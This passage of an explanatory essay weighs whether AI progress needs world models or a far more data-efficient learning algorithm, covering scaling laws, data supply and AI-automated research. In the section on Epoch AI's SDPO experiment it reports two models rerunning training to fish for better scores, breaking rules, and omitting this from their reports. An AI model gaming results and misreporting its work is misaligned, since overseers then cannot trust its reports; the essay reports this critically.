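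In September, World Labs presented its newest model, Atlas, which it trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data (*Atlas*, 2026). Atlas can generate up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user chooses, reconstruct a real place from a few photographs, and help turn recordings into simulations for robots. World Labs says it outperforms specialised 3D-reconstruction models and keeps improving with more compute. Atlas is much closer to today's language models than to JEPA, because it is a large network that learns to generate what comes next and, by the company's account, gets better with scale.

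Four weeks later, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. The deal should close by the end of 2026. The company said it needed to scale up and get closer to the hardware. AMI may now be the main independent company pursuing this approach.

The two companies use "world model" to mean quite different things, which is common. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field (蒋, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She adds that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence people hope for.

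### Does intelligence need eyes, ears or a body?

Patel argues that rich sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people get far less of it and are no less intelligent. Someone born blind receives none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet has the same general intelligence as anyone else. Patel estimates that a typical person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A deaf person who signs and reads takes in far fewer and is just as intelligent.

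The usual reply is that blind and deaf people still act and touch. A blind toddler drops cups, bumps into tables and finds things by reaching for them. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a blind three-year-old to "look up", and she raised her hands. Sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. The girl had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" from touch. But touch probably carries much less data than sight, so people who make this reply can still argue that a body matters, but they give up LeCun's point about the quantity of data.

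How much action a learner needs is less clear. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, never walk unaided but usually have normal intelligence. However, they can still see, hear, speak and ask other people to move things for them. No human case removes every sense and every way of acting at once, and every human starts with an evolved brain.

### What models have learned about objects from text

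A language model trained only on text comes closer to that missing case, because it has no senses or body. In 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly. People seldom write such facts down, but a model can infer many of them from other text.

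Some of this knowledge has a spatial structure. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of real places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained on text. 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, so it had apparently not learned a usable map. Unlike a frontier model, it had read nothing else about New York, but the study still shows that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world behind them.

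Most of the failures Li lists involve judging how far away something is, how big it is, or how it would look from another angle. The models she described had trained on images as well as text, so adding images had not been enough. Models have improved quickly since she wrote, but while text covers physical facts surprisingly well, such as that a cup falls when the hand holding it opens, it covers physical skills badly, such as closing a gripper around the cup's rim.

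A developer may not have to choose between learning from the physical world and learning from language. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder, which had trained without any language, to a language model. The combined system set records for models of its size on several tests of questions about videos, including a score of 84% on PerceptionTest. If that approach keeps working, the labs that already have the best language models could add learning from the physical world to their current methods themselves.

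## The case that a far more data-efficient algorithm remains to be found

V-JEPA 2 saw far more video than any four-year-old has, so a child's advantage may come from how the brain learns rather than how much data it gets. Gu's efficiency view rests on this idea, and three people have developed it in more detail: Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist; Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute; and Patel, the podcast host. Like Gu, all three take people as proof that a far more data-efficient way of learning exists, but none of the three has published a method that achieves it.

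### Two hundred million tokens

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He rounds this to 200 million tokens and estimates that a frontier model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has received 50,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has received a million times as much. Even Olmo 3, a small model, was trained on about 30,000 times as much.

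The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the extra data is needed for the model to know far more than any adult, including dozens of languages and the manuals for obscure software. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap in data is due to the model's breadth and how much to poor learning.

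Skills that a model learns after pretraining make a better test of data efficiency, because by then the model has already trained on trillions of tokens. For each new skill, according to Patel's essay, labs hire at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking guides. An educated person doesn't need that many teachers to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

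Patel also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the 16 years of life before that, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. This example is weaker than it looks because small networks need more data to reach the same skill, and the network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. In many Teslas, that computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each.

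### Why a bigger model would not close the gap

If small networks need more data, perhaps a large enough one could learn from as little as a person does. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel puts today's frontier models at about 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger than these models.

A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss, lets us estimate how much that would help. The best-known one comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

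L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is that from having too few tokens. Hoffmann's team fitted the constants A, B, a and b to the results of training runs, and found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

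Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by 0.34% of its value and raises the data term by 0.28% of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ

The size term is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. That allows the number of tokens to fall by a factor of:

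(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this up to 10. For a model 20 times larger instead of infinitely large, the same formula gives a saving of about 4.5 times.

These figures assume that the developer started from the best split. In practice, developers often train a smaller model on more tokens, because it is cheaper to run once it's trained. If a model was trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens per weight, making it infinitely large would cut the data needed by a factor of about 34, which is still far below 50,000.

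Nobody has trained an infinitely large model, and the formula describes only one way of training. Size might help much more with a different method. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests training a very large network at a very high learning rate, so that each example changes the weights a lot. Branwen expects such a network to do badly and memorise little until late in training, then settle on a solution that generalises well. Branwen got the idea from an article about why adults can't remember their early childhood.

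### One algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes (2025) makes the boldest version of the case in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning.

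The human genome is too small for inborn knowledge to explain why people learn from so little data. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, over 6,000 times as much. Genes can therefore describe how to build a learner but not store a trained network of that size. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

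Byrnes also thinks the brain does something different from imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language. Byrnes argues that a language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't do that. Other kinds of AI have done a little of this, though. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, simulated agents that had to cooperate invented a simple language.

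Byrnes guesses that researchers could train a human-level AI from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, using 1,000 times less computation than developers were using on language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a human-level AI would need about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do that in a little over three weeks at full speed, and Byrnes expects researchers to use about that many. A single gaming card might take many months.

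This guess is much less well supported than the rest of the argument because it depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. If each synapse needed even one byte, a brain-sized network would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. He could still be right if most synapses do much less than a model's weight does. People can also learn from little data by doing a lot of computation on each piece, so an algorithm that needs less data may still need a lot of computation to run.

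Byrnes hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon, because he expects it to lead quickly to a dangerous superintelligence. His forecast is 5 to 25 years.

### "Dramatically worse than people"

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with today's models is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that does very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when asked to fix one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

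To explain this, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He suspects that developers also design RL tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores without improving the model much elsewhere.

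Coding agents have improved greatly since that interview, so the bug example is out of date. But his broader claim is about how models learn skills, and a model could become excellent at programming while needing far more practice than a person.

Patel asked whether there are two problems, the amount of data and the difficulty of teaching. Sutskever's junior researchers learn from him by reading his code and hearing how he thinks, without a verifiable reward for each lesson. Sutskever responded by discussing the value function, the learner's running estimate of how well things are going. A teenager learning to drive, for example, can tell immediately when they're driving badly. The case of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks suggests to him that emotions are part of the human value function. But he expects value functions mainly to speed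 up reinforcement learning. He thinks better generalisation will need another principle, which he said he has ideas about but can't discuss. He forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever is testing those ideas at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI raised its first $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By April 2025 its valuation was $32 billion and its investors included Google's parent company, as Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Google also agreed to sell SSI access to Google's AI chips. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, but Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta.

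The original plan was to take a "straight shot" to safe superintelligence, without selling anything first, to avoid competing in the market. Sutskever sounded less sure of this by late 2025. He told Patel that he now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. The system he described would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it.

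SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Patel noted that outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that other labs spend much of their money on serving users and building products, and that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he co-created, used two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer won people over because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and that a lab with 50 promising ideas can't tell from small tests which one will do the same.

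SSI can now afford larger tests. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and increase its computing power about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Press reports relayed by 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) put the investment at $5 billion, on top of about $7 billion SSI had already raised. LinkedIn listed 33 SSI employees.

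Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing, so its investment is better evidence than most venture funding. But Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips, and SSI had published no notable papers or models that outsiders could check. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close, but no launch seems to have followed.

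### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Sutskever argues that people may simply have better machine learning, because they learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that people may need little data for sight and movement because most of the learning happened over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He told Patel that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home. But people might do mathematics with much older abilities for judging space and quantity, so evolution could also partly explain how quickly they learn it.

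Prior knowledge helps people learn new tasks quickly. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Comparing people with a program that starts from nothing therefore exaggerates how well people learn. But players pick up much of that knowledge during their own lives, from the limited data that Patel counts.

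Patel's essay suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to predict or achieve. The genome could hold these as well as facts, and they could be more useful while still fitting in a small genome. If they explain most of the human advantage, the missing algorithm may be a long list of finely tuned goals, which would be much harder to rediscover than one elegant rule.

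### Why has nobody found it?

Researchers have tried many alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba. Several match it, but none clearly beats it. This could mean that network design doesn't matter much and that most progress comes from scale. It could also mean that the designs share a weakness, since developers train nearly all of them to predict the next token and adjust the weights in the same way. The results are good evidence that a new network design alone won't produce a better learner, but they are little evidence about whether a new way of training would.

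Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on how it learns. Byrnes concedes that dozens of theories contradict each other and that simulations based on them remain toy models, but he expects the thousands of papers on details of the brain to become useful once someone has the outline. Testing such theories at full scale also became cheap only recently. By one rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. Still, decades of failure suggest that the algorithm is either hard to find or more complicated than Byrnes thinks.

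A far more data-efficient algorithm could remain undiscovered despite the money at stake, because a large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve a problem quickly. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with such obvious profits. But people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes also pointed out in 2025 that a $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, had not produced a proof.

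A reader's long comment on Byrnes's essay accepts that a better algorithm may exist but doubts that it will arrive complete. The reader points out that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took years of work. An early version of the new algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and developers would probably combine it with language models. In that case, the first useful version would run in a large data centre, long before anyone could train one on a gaming card.

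### Wasteful training can still pay

Patel thinks the human advantage is real but also gives the best reason to think it may not matter much. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before they could write software, nobody would pay to train them. A lab can train a model this way because it does so once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. Developers can also cover most common office tasks by adding them to the training data, even if the model learns each one inefficiently.

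This works less well for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, when he wrote his essay. For these jobs, he writes, the labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find the more efficient algorithm.

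## The case that the present recipe is enough, or will find its own successor

If labs automate AI research, systems that lack a data-efficient learning algorithm could still discover one. This is the boldest argument for staying with pretraining and RL, but many defenders of today's methods don't rely on it. Some expect large-scale pretraining and RL to keep producing general ability, which would make a replacement unnecessary. Others accept that models learn inefficiently but think labs can afford the waste.

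### The curve has not bent

In a November 2016 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Morgan S revisited the post in *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026).

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published early scaling laws for language models, which showed smooth improvement, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that every ability the company can measure has so far followed the same kind of curve, including vaguer ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Anthropic concedes that the curve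 might flatten and that further progress might then require a replacement for the transformer, but it thinks this is unlikely.

Pachocki makes the same case for OpenAI by linking loss to ability. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But the later models also had much more RL, so lower loss can't account for all of the improvement.

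Comparing models with the same pretraining loss is one way to separate gains from pretraining from other gains. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the frontier labs. If it did, and pretraining stopped improving, the index would still rise about half as fast as it does now.

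Patel doubts that this progress is as general as it looks. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he compares today's models to Frankenstein's monster, sewn together from a billion carefully made examples. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for consultants to write up template market research. If scale alone produced general ability, labs presumably wouldn't need to pay for examples like these. But Patel thinks the labs can make a lot of money this way.

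### Paying once for a skill

Because a lab teaches a skill once and then reuses it, whether the teaching pays for itself depends on how often people use the skill:

uses needed to break even = cost of teaching ÷ (price per use − running cost per use)

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A lab wants its model to turn messy spreadsheets into clear financial reports. It hires 300 analysts for 200 hours each at $150 an hour, which costs $9 million, and spends another $11 million on compute and engineers. It charges $1 per report, and each report costs 50 cents to run. The lab breaks even after:

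$20,000,000 ÷ ($1.00 − $0.50) = 40 million reports

Suppose a rival has an algorithm that learns a thousand times more efficiently, so teaching the same skill costs $20,000. The table shows the teaching cost per use, again with illustrative numbers.

| Total uses of the skill | Today's method | Efficient method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 cents | 0.002 cents |
| 40 million | 50 cents | 0.05 cents |
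| 10,000 | $2,000 | $2 |

A more data-efficient rival saves about 2 cents per use on a skill that people use a billion times, and customers would barely notice the difference. On a skill used 10,000 times, such as applying one company's unusual refund rules, the same total saving comes to $2,000 per use. A customer might pay an extra $2, but not that much. Poor data efficiency therefore hardly matters for common tasks, but it prices the labs out of rare ones. How much this limits them depends on how much of the economy's work consists of rare tasks, which nobody has measured well.

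Copying also weakens the argument. Patel suspects that data drives progress more than clever training tricks do, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months and rivals can distil public models. Suppose the lab in the example sells 40 million reports a year, but after four months a competitor copies the skill and pushes the price down to the running cost. The lab would have recovered only $6.7 million of its $20 million. It could still use the analysts' examples to train its next model, so not all of the remaining $13.3 million would be lost. Patel says the labs' revenue so far suggests that teaching common tasks is enormously valuable.

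The argument also fails when the teacher is a single user. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, imagined an agent that learned on the job but 100 times more slowly than a person. If a human colleague needed five to ten demonstrations of a task, the agent would need 500 to 1,000. No employer would put up with that, however cheap the agent was.

### What would happen if scaling stalled

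The labs may eventually need a better method. Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think this would delay powerful AI for a long time. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten were particularly struck by its point that the labs are content to scale while scaling works, but could all switch to intensive research at once if it stopped working. They would then find the new paradigm, if there is one.

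Another reader objected that the labs are in a race and already working hard on every available approach, so they may have little effort in reserve. Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence have raised billions of dollars to look for alternatives without waiting for a stall. But the frontier labs have far more compute and staff, and they use most of both to improve and run the current kind of model. A stall would free some of those resources for other research. This would probably shorten the search, but no one can say by how much, because no one knows how hard the missing idea is to find.

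The labs also expect AI to do much of the search for a successor. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. One Anthropic employee said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

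That could speed up the search for a new paradigm a lot or only a little, depending on how much of the search consists of testing:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time spent on ideas + share spent on testing ÷ 10)

Research goes about five times faster if ideas take up 10% of the time, but less than twice as fast if they take up half. These shares are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic's argument explains faster incremental progress better than it predicts a new paradigm. Anthropic says it's unclear whether today's methods can produce a model with good judgement about which problems to work on.

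### How much research AI does already

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed tracking the share of AI research and development done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method behind that figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

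An obvious weakness of the figure is that Claude graded its own share of the work. The figure is also little evidence of who has the ideas, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without ever deciding which new methods to try.

An outside review found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's model development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

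The estimate is very uncertain. The new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

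OpenAI reports similar trends. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI also says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Most of this is help with methods that people already know.

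Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October result suggests that a lab can hand over most of its coding to AI without speeding up much, perhaps because experiments still have to wait for chips.

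### Reinventing a known training method

The most direct test of whether AI can find new training methods is to hide one from a model and see whether it comes up with something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by Epoch AI. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a model learn from feedback on its mistakes. A copy of the model receives the feedback, and training moves the original's predictions towards the copy's. The model learns more from each attempt this way than it would from a bare pass or fail.

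Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains made by breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and that small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

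Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's report omitted them. A lab that used these models as researchers would have to check every result, which would take up the human time it was hoping to save.

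The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as such, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

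The test was hard in that Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find something as good. But SDPO only improves the RL stage, and a new paradigm would be a much bigger discovery.

Other tests point the same way:

- Prime Intellect ran several models on an AI research task without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled ones in published papers.
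- CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, had agents work on two research questions that people had studied but not yet published. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of their papers. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) discusses the project.
- Five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours and access to Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

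The best result on the other side comes from Anthropic, which gave Claude agents the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the question and the scoring. But it shows that agents can sometimes beat researchers at open-ended work when the goal is clear.

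### Can a system built on imitation invent its replacement?

Critics think these failures have a common cause, which some commenters at Astral Codex Ten describe in terms of "hyperpolation". Interpolation fills in the gaps between known examples, extrapolation continues a pattern beyond them, and hyperpolation moves in a direction the examples don't contain. A researcher who tries a larger model is extrapolating, while one who replaces next-token prediction with a goal nobody has used before is doing something closer to hyperpolation. If models learn mainly by imitating what people have written, they may be weakest at the step a new paradigm requires.

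Others replied that people are bad at hyperpolation too, which is partly why new paradigms are rare. Today's models also do more than imitate. With the help of RL, they have proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. Some of those proofs needed ideas that weren't in any textbook, which is the best evidence against the critics' strong claim.

However, a checker can verify a proof with certainty, while a new training method has to be tested with experiments. These are slow and noisy, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. An early version of a better method may also perform worse than one that engineers have tuned for years. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after a few discouraging runs even though the method works, and an automated researcher could discard a new paradigm in the same way. Labs could tell their agents to persist with unpromising ideas, but they would then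 have to choose which of the thousands deserve the compute. Anthropic calls this skill research taste and says people are still better at it.

The gap in research judgement may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A model shown how the session ended rated Claude's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. Correcting a detour also takes much less imagination than replacing the method that trained Claude.

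## Are models running out of data or learning more from it?

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that developers had used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before, but this may not refute their claim. A lab can lower its loss by finding more text, choosing text better, building a bigger model, or using an algorithm that learns more from each page. Only the last of these would bring models closer to learning as efficiently as people do.

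### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply is *Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who revised it in June 2024. They put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after excluding text too poor to help a model and allowing for good text to be used more than once. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, they expected language models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had expected high-quality text to run out sooner, but they changed their forecast partly because well-filtered web pages turned out to train models about as well as books and papers.

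The top of that range is ten times the bottom, but the dates span only six years because datasets grow exponentially. If a lab multiplies its dataset by 2.5 every year, having ten times as much text delays running out by only two and a half years. Patel estimates that frontier models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest datasets may be close to the size of the whole stock.

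How soon a lab runs out also depends on the size of its models. The Chinchilla results imply that training compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per weight, and training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model that used the entire stock at that ratio would have 15 trillion weights and need:

6 × 15 trillion weights × 300 trillion tokens ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

That is over 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so text would not be the limit for some time. But labs train smaller models for longer, and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to weights. At 100 times the ratio, a model with 150 billion weights would use all 300 trillion tokens and need only 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, about half of what Grok 4 took. A lab short of text can therefore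 build a larger model instead, if it is willing to pay more each time someone uses it.

### Repeating text and making more

Developers can also train on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion weights, to find out how much a repeat is worth. They fitted this formula, where r is the number of extra passes through the text:

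value of the dataset = fresh tokens × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

Training on a dataset four times is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times. Repetition could therefore delay a shortage by a few years, but the later passes use a lot of compute for little benefit.

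Repetition also limits how strictly a developer can filter its data. A lab that keeps only the best tenth of its text has to go through that tenth ten times to train for as long as it would with one pass over all of it. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over heavily filtered text give worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, has no obvious upper limit. Its reputation suffered in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models get worse over several generations if each one is trained on the previous one's output. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first. But in that experiment the synthetic text replaced the human text. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added synthetic text to the original human text that same year, the models stayed stable.

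Labs also use models to rewrite good human text. Moonshot tried this with its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original passages answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewritings answered 28.9%. The rewritings contained no new facts, so the second model learned more from the same information. Where a program can check the answer, as with code and formal proofs, synthetic data can also contain results that no person has written down.

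Nobody outside the labs knows how much synthetic data can add to the supply of useful training data at frontier scale. Patel and Han say the labs obviously use a lot of it, but they didn't test whether it can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse. If it can't, they expect pretraining to lose its main source of progress, though they have no particular reason to think this is happening.

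### Better text or better models?

Patel and Han call data the main source of progress, based on an experiment with public methods from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published body of text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe on 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. They couldn't fairly compare losses between models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

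At the largest budget, newer text made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A model trained on 2025 text reached a given score with about a twelfth of the compute that older text required. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Newer text therefore helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

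The 2019 text, OpenWebText, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and had only about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb, a 2025 collection, started from broad scrapes of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

This experiment probably overstates how much data matters at the frontier. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Junk text hurts small models more because they have little capacity, while a very large model can take in a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design made large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A test on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

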